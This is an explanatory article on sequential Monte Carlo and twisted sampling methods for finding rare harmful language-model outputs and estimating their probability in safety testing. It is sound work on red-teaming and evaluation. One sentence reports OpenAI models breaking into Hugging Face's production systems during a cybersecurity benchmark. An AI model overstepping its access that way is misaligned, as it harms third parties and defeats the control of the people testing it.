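# Finding rare harmful outputs of a language model with sequential Monte Carlo

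## Rare harmful outputs and the distribution to be sampled

Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for sampling from a probability distribution that can't be sampled directly but whose values are easy to compute, up to a constant. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applied these algorithms to text. One of its test cases was a small story-writing model that very rarely produces toxic stories. AI safety testers could use this method to obtain harmful outputs too rare to appear in ordinary testing, in roughly the proportions in which the model would write them.

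A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program draws one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole completion x is therefore a product:

p0(x) = p0(x₁ | prompt) · p0(x₂ | prompt, x₁) · … · p0(x_T | prompt, x₁ … x_{T−1})

The base model, p0, is the fixed model under test. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible completions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ completions of 20 tokens.

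Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so checks only one of a model's possible answers to each prompt. If that answer is a refusal, the rest of the distribution goes unexamined. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) took four open models that gave no harmful greedy answer to any of 100 harmful requests. They then followed the more likely branches of each model's continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.004 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.211, about a fiftyfold difference, although the two had the same results under greedy decoding. Because the method discards unlikely branches to keep the tree manageable, it finds fairly common harmful outputs that greedy decoding misses, but it misses many of the rarer ones.

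All of this requires a harm scorer to decide which completions are harmful. The scorer may be a trained classifier, a fixed rule such as a list of banned words, or a second language model acting as judge. An early large example came from red-teaming, which means probing a model adversarially for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, so that its developers can correct it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get bad behaviour out of AI assistants. At each turn the interface showed two answers, because the output is random and two draws roughly double the chance of catching a harmful one. The workers picked the more harmful answer. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores answers for harmlessness, then used reinforcement learning to push an assistant towards high scores.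 This is the basic form of harmlessness training. The researchers did not define "harmful" because they considered it too subjective, so the scorer learned whatever the workers' choices had in common.

Rare harmful outputs make reinforcement learning harder, as well as testing. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when that answer is sampled. As training makes bad answers rarer, it has fewer of them to learn from.

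### Why ordinary testing misses them

Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability 1 in 100,000. A tester who draws 100,000 answers will see no harmful ones with probability (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000, or about 0.37. A tester who sees none can rule out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above roughly 3 in 100,000.

Estimating the probability of a harmful answer takes far more draws than finding one example. If the true probability is p and the tester makes n draws, the observed share of harmful answers has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires np = 100, or about a hundred harmful answers, which takes ten million draws when p is 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of about a million draws for the same probability, but that many draws would yield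 only about ten harmful answers and a relative error of about 32%.

When harmful outputs are rarer still, plain sampling finds none and estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) treat probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as out of reach for plain sampling. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% relative error would take a hundred billion samples. Both papers sample random prompts and look at the model's most likely next token, rather than sampling many answers to one prompt, but the same arithmetic applies.

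Repeated sampling from real models can find harmful outputs that a single answer per request misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The models' safety ranking also changed with more sampling. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about a thousand samples per request.

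How much a one-in-a-million answer matters depends on how many answers the model gives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can pass a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a behaviour with probability one in a million would occur about 2,500 times daily. Some behaviours are serious enough that a single occurrence matters. For example, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) mention in *PosteriorBench* that OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark.

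These multiplications require the average probability of harm over all the prompts users send, with each prompt weighted by how often it is sent. The probability measured for one prompt may be far from that average, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### The target distribution

Sampling methods need a precise statement of what they are supposed to sample. It starts from a potential φ, a non-negative function of a whole completion, built from the harm scorer, that fixes how much each completion counts. Multiplying the base model's probability by the potential and rescaling gives the target distribution:

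σ(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(x) · φ(x), summed over all completions x

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it by summation, because there are too many completions to list. Its meaning depends on the potential.

The simplest potential φ is a threshold, equal to 1 if the score passes a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The target is then the base model's output distribution conditioned on the output being harmful, and Z is the probability of a harmful output. For their toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off so that the classifier had to assign toxicity a probability above 99%.

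A softer choice for φ is the classifier's probability of harm itself. Z is then the average of that probability over the base model's outputs. If the classifier is well calibrated on those outputs, so that, for example, 30% of the texts it scores 0.3 are harmful, Z again equals the true probability that the base model produces a harmful output.

The third option is an exponentiated score, φ(x) = exp(β·h(x)), where h is a harm score with no fixed range (often a reward model's score with the sign reversed) and β sets how strongly harm is weighted. Z can then exceed one and is no longer a probability. In reinforcement learning, (1/β)·log Z is the highest value any sampler can reach when its value is its average harm score minus 1/β times its divergence from the base model. The sampler that reaches this maximum is σ.

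An invented example with only four possible completions shows the differences. The last three columns give each completion's share of the target, using β = 1 for the exponentiated score and a threshold of 0.99 on the classifier probability.

| Completion | p0 | Classifier probability | Harm score h | Threshold | Classifier probability as φ | Exponentiated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless story | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 24.4% | 25.5% |
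| Mild insult | 0.0099 | 0.30 | 4 | 0% | 73.2% | 13.9% |
| Crude abuse | 0.00009 | 0.995 | 9 | 90% | 2.2% | 18.8% |
| Elaborate abuse | 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 12 | 10% | 0.2% | 41.9% |
| Z | | | | 0.0001 | 0.0041 | 3.89 |

With the classifier probability as the potential, the two abusive texts together make up less than 3% of the target, because the insult is a hundred times more common than both combined and the classifier still gives it 0.30. Mild text is likely to dominate the target in this way whenever it is plentiful and the potential is soft. Raising the classifier probability to a power corrects this. With the tenth power, which Zhao and colleagues used for one demonstration, the two abusive texts make up more than 99.9% of the target.

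Researchers use a graded score instead of a threshold mostly because samplers have to learn, and a threshold may give them nothing to learn from. Zhao and colleagues used the classifier probability in their main comparison of toxic-story samplers because it gives a smoother training signal. In the 2025 paper on reducing undesirable outputs, Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a threshold and got worse results than with an exponentiated score. They suspect that a threshold gives the sampler no signal when no draw passes it, whereas a graded score always ranks some draws above others. They describe their testing as limited.

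### What the target is not

The target depends on how often the base model writes a text as well as how harmful the text is, so the most harmful text may get little of the probability. In the example, elaborate abuse is the worst text, but under the threshold it gets only a tenth of the target because the base model writes crude abuse nine times as often. Raising β in the exponentiated score shifts the target towards the worst text, and at β = 2 elaborate abuse already gets 98% of it. A high β may suit someone who wants an upper limit on severity, but it gives a poor picture of what users would meet.

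The target is the harmful text that the unmodified base model would write. A tester can get plenty of profanity by instructing the model to swear or pushing its internal activations in a toxic direction, but the result can differ greatly from the base model's own rare profanity. Xun and colleagues asked a small model what "get sandbagged" means and collected the rare answers containing a certain swear word. The genuine answer they print as an example is a dictionary-style explanation that uses the word in passing, in a comparison with other phrases. The activation-steered version produced a string of obscene fragments and non-words, and a developer would learn little from it about how the unmodified model fails. A sampler can still use text from an altered model if it corrects each sample by an importance weight, which depends on how likely the base model was to write the same text.

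σ is a distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Much red-teaming instead searches for prompts that provoke harm. The two tasks can be combined by using a prompt found by search as the fixed prompt for sampling. Xun and colleagues note that p0 could cover conversations in which another model plays the user. A sample from the target would then include both the user's message and the answer.

The decoding settings are also part of p0. A common setting removes the least likely tokens at every step, so any harmful text that contains a removed token has probability zero under both p0 and the target distribution. Results at one setting therefore do not carry over to another.

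### Behaviours without degrees

Liu, Didier and colleagues define a rare event as a score passing a threshold. This suits toxicity, which can be scored by degree, but many unwanted behaviours have no such scale. Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of practical interest are yes-or-no, such as whether an agent tries to break into a website or whether an answer contains a slur. They gave the methods in their benchmark only a binary label because, they argue, a graded signal has to be designed afresh for each behaviour and makes any method that relies on it look better than it is.

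The definition of σ still works when outputs are labelled only yes or no, because a threshold potential requires only that label. But the search becomes harder, because ten thousand harmless answers all receive the same zero and their labels don't show which came close. Unfinished texts still differ in how likely they are to end in the behaviour, but an algorithm has to estimate that likelihood, and without positive examples it has little evidence for that estimate.

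### When the scorer is wrong

A sampler targets whatever the scorer flags, including harmless outputs flagged by mistake, and when the behaviour is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier, a scorer from a standard set of jailbreak tests, with the majority vote of three people on 596 completions. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful completions, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Together with its overall accuracy of 90.1%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless completions. Many of the test items came from jailbreak attempts, so a good share of the harmless ones are probably borderline, and the classifier should wrongly flag ordinary refusals much less often.

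Suppose the false-alarm rate is far better, at 1 in 1,000, detection stays at 97.4%, and the true probability of harm is 1 in 100,000. Ten million draws then contain 100 harmful answers. The scorer flags 97 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged answers is harmful, and Z is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true probability of harm. Even a perfect sampler of σ would return mostly false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly the rate of harm for even half of the flagged answers to be harmful.

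Gao suggests correcting a reported attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, by multiplying it by the scorer's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. For rare outputs, precision has to be measured on the flagged answers themselves. A benchmark figure would be too high, because close to half of the 596 test completions were harmful and precision falls sharply as harm gets rarer. With a good sampler, people can read a few hundred draws from the target, count the harmful ones and multiply Z by their share. In the example, they would find about three harmful answers in 300, which is too few for an accurate correction but enough to show that most flagged answers are not harmful.

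The other remedy is a stricter threshold. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad only if its reward was below −5, on a scale from about −7 to 7, because nonsense and irrelevant text also tended to score low, though seldom that low. They accepted that they would miss some bad outputs. Xun and colleagues avoided labelling error by using behaviours that a text-matching rule can check exactly, such as containing a Chinese character, but such a rule is only a proxy for the harm it stands for.

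Judge error alone is unlikely to explain why 74.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B drew at least one flagged answer in 10,000, unless Llama's refusals are much harder to score than other models'. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would by itself put 63% of requests into that count. But the judge used for Llama flagged an answer on only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If all of those flags were false and the errors fell evenly across requests, the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000.

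### Rejection sampling, exact and slow

Rejection sampling draws exactly from σ. It samples a completion x from the base model and keeps it with probability φ(x)/M, where M is at least as large as any value of φ. The probability of drawing and keeping x is proportional to p0(x)·φ(x), so the kept completions follow σ. With a threshold potential, M is 1, and the procedure amounts to generating completions and keeping the harmful ones.

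Rejection sampling needs an average of M/Z draws per kept sample. At a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, that means 100,000 generations for one example, and the toxic stories in the work of Zhao and colleagues could take hundreds of thousands. With an exponentiated score, M must be at least as large as the highest value any text could get, which is usually unknown. In the four-completion example, that value is known to be about 163,000, so rejection sampling would need about 42,000 draws per kept sample even though Z is 3.89.

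Xun and colleagues generated 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, so that they could test faster methods against true samples. With that many answers, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 would still appear about 500 times per prompt. To keep the computation manageable, they used a model with 0.8 billion parameters and limited answers to 50 tokens. Studying a new behaviour only requires relabelling the stored answers, but a new prompt or a retrained model requires generating a full new set.

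### Measuring the gap: forward and reverse KL

Faster samplers are approximate, and judging them takes a measure of how far a sampler q is from the target. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which averages the logarithm of a probability ratio. It comes in two directions:

forward KL: KL(σ‖q) = Σ σ(x) · log[σ(x)/q(x)]

reverse KL: KL(q‖σ) = Σ q(x) · log[q(x)/σ(x)]

Forward KL averages over samples from the target σ and grows when the sampler q gives too little probability to kinds of harmful output that the base model produces. Reverse KL averages over samples from q and grows when q gives too much probability to texts that the base model is very unlikely to produce. Both are zero only when q and σ are equal.

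The threshold target in the example is 90% crude abuse and 10% elaborate abuse. A sampler that writes only crude abuse has a reverse KL of 0.11, which is close to perfect, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces the elaborate kind. A sampler that writes each kind half the time has a reverse KL of 0.51 and a forward KL of 0.37. A method judged on reverse KL alone can therefore score well while missing a whole class of failures.

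With a yes-or-no potential, reverse KL is infinite for any sampler that can produce a harmless text. Xun and colleagues therefore compute both divergences on the harmful outputs only, and separately report the hit rate, the share of a sampler's outputs that show the behaviour. They also cap each text's contribution to the forward KL at 50 to keep it finite. On the "get sandbagged" prompt, a model fine-tuned on true samples scored 3.1 forward and 4.3 reverse, compared with 25.1 and 25.2 for a prompted model and 50.0 and 47.3 for the steered model. KL is an average of log ratios, so a reverse KL of 25 means that the prompted model's harmful answers were, in the geometric average, e²⁵ or about 70 billion times more likely under that model than under the target. KL also adds up over tokens, so values for long and short answers are hard to compare.

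Substituting the definition of σ shows what a tester needs in order to compute the two:

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log(q(x) / (p0(x)·φ(x)))] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log(p0(x)·φ(x) / q(x))] − log Z

E_q and E_σ are averages over samples from q and from σ. Both lines contain log Z, and the forward one also needs samples from the target. Xun and colleagues set aside 250 target samples for each task. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 draws, collecting that many by rejection takes about 25 million draws.

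## Importance weights, particles and resampling

Importance sampling avoids the cost of rejection by drawing from a distribution that produces harmful text more often than the base model does, then correcting for the difference. The distribution that supplies the draws is the proposal, q. It could be the base model with an extra instruction in its prompt, or a fine-tuned copy. Each draw x gets an importance weight:

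w(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x)

A harmful text that the proposal overproduces gets a small weight, and one that it underproduces gets a large weight. On average over the proposal's draws, the weight equals Z, because q cancels:

E_q[w(x)] = Σ q(x) · p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x) = Σ p0(x) · φ(x) = Z

The mean weight of K draws, written Ẑ, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant, which means that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. To compute Ẑ, a tester needs the probability of each text under both models, and a chat window doesn't show these probabilities.

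Suppose that in the four-completion example a proposal produces the crude abuse half the time and the elaborate abuse the other half. With the threshold potential, each completion's weight is its base-model probability divided by one half. The probabilities are 0.00009 and 0.00001, so the weights are 0.00018 and 0.00002. Their average is 0.0001, the correct Z.

The weights also turn the draws into approximate samples from the target. The tester divides each weight by the sum of all K to get self-normalised weights, then picks one draw with those probabilities. Crude abuse has nine times the weight of elaborate abuse, so a batch with equal numbers of both yields crude abuse 90% of the time, as the target requires. With fewer draws, the result stays closer to the proposal, which writes crude abuse half the time. Picking from one draw therefore gives crude abuse 50% of the time, from two draws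 70%, and from ten 88%. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, state the general result that the estimate of Z is unbiased for any number of draws, whereas the estimated target is biased and becomes exact only as the number of draws grows.

The proposal must give some probability to every text that has any under the target. If a proposal writes only crude abuse, every draw gets the same weight, 0.00009, and nothing in the weights shows that elaborate abuse, a tenth of the target, is missing. A proposal that writes elaborate abuse once in a million draws technically meets the requirement, but most of its batches would look the same as those from the first proposal.

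### Why one weight takes over

A text's weight includes a factor for every token, the ratio of its base-model probability to its proposal probability, so small mismatches multiply. Suppose that at every step the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, while the proposal gives them 0.5 each. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5. After 50 tokens, a text with 30 of the likelier tokens has 59,049 times the weight of a text with 20 of them, although the proposal often produces both kinds of text.

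Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) call this weight degeneracy in their tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*. As the sequence gets longer, the largest self-normalised weight approaches one and the others approach zero, so a single sample ends up standing for the whole target. The usual measure of the problem is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_K)² / (w₁² + … + w_K²)

The effective sample size of K draws is K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Ten draws of abuse, five of each kind, have an effective sample size of 6.1. In the two-token example, one effective sample takes about 87 draws for texts of 20 tokens and about 70,000 for texts of 50. A high value doesn't guarantee a good sample, since the proposal that never writes elaborate abuse has an effective sample size of K, the maximum.

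Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the forward KL divergence from target to proposal. If the base model is the proposal and the potential is always 0 or 1, that divergence is log(1/Z), so the number of draws is on the order of 1/Z, which is no better than rejection sampling.

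### The algorithm, token by token

Importance sampling applies its correction only once a text is finished. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that it is often clear much earlier whether a text can still succeed, so finishing the hopeless ones wastes computation. Sequential Monte Carlo makes the correction during generation. It needs an intermediate score ψ_t, a non-negative number that roughly measures how promising a text of t tokens is. The score may come from a hand-written rule or a learned twist function.

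1. Start K particles, all of them empty texts after the same prompt, with ψ₀ = 1.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the proposal.
3. Give each particle an incremental weight, which covers only the new token: w_t = [p0(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) / q(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})] · [ψ_t(x₁ … x_t) / ψ_{t−1}(x₁ … x_{t−1})].
4. Record the average of the K incremental weights.
5. Resample: draw K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Heavy particles tend to be copied several times and light ones to disappear. All K then continue with equal weight.
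6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the texts are complete. At the last token, the potential φ replaces ψ, and the final weights serve to pick a sample, as in importance sampling.

The estimate of Z is the product of the recorded averages:

Ẑ = (average of w₁) · (average of w₂) · … · (average of w_T)

A toy model illustrates the benefit of resampling. It generates three tokens, each independently "b" with probability 0.1, and only "bbb" is harmful, so the probability of a harmful output is Z = 0.001. Fifty plain draws include at least one harmful output with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

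Sequential Monte Carlo can instead grow 50 particles together, with the model itself as the proposal and an intermediate score of 1 for a text made up only of "b" and 0 for any other. After the first token, about five particles survive, and resampling fills all 50 places with copies of them. The same happens after the second token. Each round has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, about 0.5%, of leaving no survivors, so the run ends with a hit 98.5% of the time. It generates 150 tokens, the same number as the 50 plain draws, but plain sampling would need about 4,200 draws to have the same chance of a hit. If 6, 4 and 5 of the 50 particles survive the three rounds, the estimated probability of a hit is 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.00096.

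That estimate happens to be closer to the true value than most would be. Its relative standard error is 80%, and plain sampling would need about 1,550 draws to match that. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 2,700 particles, compared with 100,000 plain draws.

A proposal that always writes "b" would do better still. Every token would get the weight 0.1, and every run would return exactly 0.001, even with one particle. This proposal is the target distribution, and sampling from the target makes the product of each particle's token weights equal to Z.

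The toy model is also an unusually easy case, because each token shows immediately whether a text can still become a hit. If the intermediate score were 1 for every unfinished text, resampling would copy particles at random. The expected number of hits among the 50 particles would still be 0.05, but duplicates would concentrate the hits in fewer runs, so the chance of finding any in a given run would fall below 4.9%.

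### Unbiased, and often wrong

A poor intermediate score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change its average. Without resampling, this is because each score appears in the numerator of one incremental weight and the denominator of the next, so the scores cancel and the product of a particle's incremental weights is the ordinary importance weight, p0·φ/q. If a score is ten times too high for some opening, the next step divides by that extra factor of ten.

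Resampling preserves the average too. Suppose a particle has weight w and the weights of all K particles add up to W. The particle receives K·w/W copies on average, and each copy has weight W/K, so the copies' total weight is w on average. This holds for any intermediate scores and any proposal, as Zhao and colleagues stress, provided neither gives zero to an opening that could still end in harm. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) builds this condition into its scores by allowing an opening to score zero only if every possible completion has zero potential.

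An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single run. Fifty plain draws from the toy model also give an unbiased estimate of Z, but that estimate is zero in 95.1% of batches and at least 0.02, twenty times the true value, in the rest. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013) showed that as the sequence length and the number of particles grow in proportion, log(Ẑ/Z) approaches a normal distribution whose mean is minus half its variance. With a variance of 1, the median estimate is 61% of the true Z, and 69% of estimates are too low. With a variance of 4, the median is only 14% of Z, and a few very high estimates bring the average up to Z.

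A typical run makes harm look rarer than it is, which is the more dangerous error for a safety tester. The variance is roughly proportional to length divided by the number of particles, so a text twice as long needs twice as many particles for the same reliability. The theorem assumes scores bounded away from zero, which excludes yes-or-no potentials like the one in the toy model, and with those a run can also fail outright.

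### Dead runs and shared ancestors

A run fails when every particle has weight zero, because there is nothing left to copy. In the toy model this is rare with 50 particles, but with 10 particles only 28% of runs reach the end. The failed runs count as estimates of zero. A tester who discards them and averages the rest would estimate Z at 0.0036, more than three times the true value.

Loss of variety is harder to notice. Copies of a particle share all the text written before the copying and can differ only in what comes after. In the run with 6, 4 and 5 survivors, the last five particles descend from at most four of the original 50. This doesn't matter when "bbb" is the only harmful text. If the particles were stories, though, the five toxic ones would have at most four different openings, and after dozens of rounds they might all share one. Naesseth and colleagues illustrate this "path degeneracy"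 with five particles that all trace back to the same first step. A tester who sees 50 harmful stories with the same opening has learned about one way the model fails and should not count them as 50 independent findings.

The effective sample size does not reflect this loss of variety, because resampling makes all weights equal and so returns it to its maximum. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) report in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that even when 16 particles have equal weights, one round of resampling with independent draws leaves descendants of only 10.3 of them on average. They also tested diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions block by block instead of writing from left to right. On school mathematics problems, an average of 5.2 of the 16 original particles still had descendants at the end with one model, and 1.1 with another. The figures will differ for other samplers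 and tasks, but any method that copies partial texts can lose variety in this way.

The standard remedy is to resample less often. The sampler multiplies the weights from token to token and resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a chosen fraction of K. Naesseth and colleagues give one half as a common choice, Loula and colleagues mention one third, and Chan and colleagues used 0.9 in their experiments. When all weights are equal, the sampler does not resample, which avoids the pointless copying described above. The estimate of Z remains unbiased under this rule, as *Graphical model inference* (2019) shows by treating a skipped round as a special case of resampling. The rule changes little in the toy model, because with five of 50 particles alive the effective sample size is 5, and the sampler resamples anyway.

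Better resampling schemes also help. Systematic resampling replaces the K independent draws with evenly spaced pointers and a single random offset, so a particle due 2.3 copies gets two or three, and particles with equal weights all survive. Ahmadi and colleagues used a scheme that leaves the weights unequal within a fixed ratio, and raised very low weights to a floor before resampling. On the first of their two models, the number of surviving lineages rose from 5.2 to 10.0. Across all their settings, the share of problems with at least one correct particle rose by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points. The floor suits a search for a single correct answer, but it is a poor choice for estimating Z because, unlike the unequal-weight scheme alone, it changes the distribution that the particles represent.

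A third option is to revise the copies. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proposes random changes to a particle's text and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. These changes restore some variety but require more model calls.

Independent runs are the simplest protection, because particles in different runs share no ancestors beyond the prompt. To pool the runs, the tester weights each run's samples by that run's Ẑ. Weighting all runs equally would give too much influence to runs that produced only unlikely kinds of harm. If the tester uses many small runs, however, each is more likely to lose all its particles or miss the rarer openings.

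### From tracking to constrained text

The idea of copying promising partial results dates back to at least 1951, when Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described multi-level splitting. This method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies the shares of samples that survive each stage, as in the "bbb" example. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the method to estimate how often random inputs make a neural network violate a required property. The weighted ensemble sampling of Liu, Didier and colleagues belongs to the same family.

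Naesseth and colleagues date sequential importance sampling to 1969. Three groups added resampling in 1992 and 1993, creating the particle filter, which infers the hidden state of a changing system from a stream of noisy measurements. Statisticians later used the same procedure for problems where no measurements arrive over time, including some involving text. Loula and colleagues list uses in language processing from 2011 onwards.

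Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They wanted to generate text that follows a rule, such as using no word longer than five letters. The usual technique blocks any token that would immediately break the rule, but it can leave text that cannot be completed acceptably. After "The Fed says", it produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which were within the limit but could not be finished as words without exceeding it. Lew and colleagues kept the blocking as a proposal and weighted each particle by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. A text loses weight when its permitted continuations are unlikely, and resampling tends to replace it with one whose permitted continuations are more likely. To limit duplicates, they extended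 each particle in several ways and then selected a smaller set without replacement. They also stored the model's computations for shared openings to avoid repeating them.

Loula and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on Python programs, database queries, planning goals and molecules. In three of the four areas, it used a tenth as many particles as importance sampling and did at least as well. For planning goals, it did better with a fifth as many. Resampling improved accuracy in every area except database queries, where it made no significant difference.

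In these tasks, unfinished text can be checked. A six-letter word breaks the rule as soon as its sixth letter appears, and the first lines of a program can be run to see whether they crash. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) likewise uses scores for partial sentences to decide which particles to copy. But a harm scorer usually scores a whole text, and a story that turns toxic may start innocently. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to learn their intermediate scores from the model's own completions.

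## Twist functions: scoring unfinished text by how it is likely to end

Liu and colleagues explain why running the harm scorer on an unfinished text works badly early on. The scorer measures how much harm the text already contains, and most short openings contain none, so openings with very different chances of ending in harm get much the same score.

They compared several signals using weighted ensemble sampling, which sorts unfinished texts into groups at intervals and gives each group about the same number of continuations. The prompt was the start of a children's story, which the model continued toxically about once in 80,000 draws. Sorting by the harm score of the unfinished text did worse than plain sampling, giving estimates only as precise as plain sampling would give with 38% as many draws. Sorting first by the model's internal activations and only later by the harm score did better.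 The best variant in their main comparison was as precise as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many draws. After a few words, the activations evidently contain information about the ending that the harm score does not capture.

### The ideal score

A twist function, ψ_t, takes an unfinished text of t tokens and returns a non-negative number, which the sampling algorithm uses as its intermediate score. The name comes from statistics, where Nick Whiteley and Anthony Lee described "twisted particle filters" in 2014. In a tracking problem, a new measurement arrives at every step, so a particle filter can score each particle on the evidence so far. A harm scorer rates only the finished text, so the twist function has to predict that rating from the unfinished text.

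The ideal twist is the average potential over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text:

ψ*_t(x₁ … x_t) = Σ p0(x_{t+1} … x_T | x₁ … x_t) · φ(x₁ … x_T), summed over all continuations

With a yes-or-no potential, this is the probability that the base model will turn this opening into a harmful text. For the empty text it equals Z, and for a finished text it equals φ. In between, each value is an average of the values one token later:

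ψ*_t(x₁ … x_t) = Σ p0(v | x₁ … x_t) · ψ*_{t+1}(x₁ … x_t, v), summed over all next tokens v

To see why this score is ideal, consider what a perfect sampler's unfinished texts would look like. If the finished texts follow σ, then each opening must appear as often as it does among texts drawn from σ. That share is the sum of p0·φ/Z over all texts that begin with the opening. The opening's own probability is common to every term, and taking it out leaves:

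σ(x₁ … x_t) = p0(x₁ … x_t) · ψ*_t(x₁ … x_t) / Z

Reweighting the base model's openings by the ideal twist therefore gives the right distribution at every length. Only the ratios between the twist values of equal-length openings matter, since a factor they all share cancels at the next step.

In the "bbb" example, the ideal twist is 0.01 for "b", 0.1 for "bb", 1 for "bbb" and 0 for everything else. The earlier hand-written score, which was 1 for a text made up only of "b" and 0 for any other, differs from this twist only by a constant factor at each length, so it was already ideal. The relative error with 50 particles was still 80% because the proposal wrote "b" only a tenth of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that the weights stop varying altogether only if the intermediate distributions are correct and the proposal picks each next token with the probability it has under the target.

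### Choosing tokens with the twist

The twist-induced proposal multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the twist of the text that would result:

q(v | x₁ … x_{t−1}) = p0(v | x₁ … x_{t−1}) · ψ_t(x₁ … x_{t−1}, v) / S

Here S is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. Substituting this proposal into the formula for the incremental weight cancels both p0 and ψ_t, which leaves:

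w_t = S / ψ_{t−1}(x₁ … x_{t−1})

The weight no longer depends on which token the sampler draws. Every proposal that covers the necessary tokens gives the same average weight at this step, S/ψ_{t−1}, but this one gives that value every time, so no other proposal can have a lower weight variance over a single step. Because the weight is known before the draw, a sampler could also resample first and draw afterwards, which lets copies of a particle differ starting with the next token.

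With the ideal twist, S equals ψ*_{t−1} by the recursion, so every weight after the first is 1. In the "bbb" example, every token except "b" has a twist of zero, so this is the proposal that always writes "b" and returns exactly 0.001 from one particle. The algorithm starts from ψ₀ = 1, so the first weight is now 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the other two are 1.

A learned twist will be inconsistent from one step to the next, and the weights correct for this. Suppose the base model would continue an opening with "kind" 90% of the time and "cruel" 10% of the time, and the twist scores the results 0.001 and 0.05. Then S is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, and the proposal picks "cruel" about 85% of the time. If the twist scored the opening at 0.0059, the weight is 1. If it scored the opening at only 0.002, the weight is 2.95, and resampling tends to make extra copies of the particle, correcting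 for the low score one token earlier.

The sum S requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 50,000 tokens. A network can produce all of these values in one pass, just as a language model produces its next-token probabilities, but it still has to run at every step for every particle. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) uses a small network because a large one would slow the sampler down, even though it could represent a better twist.

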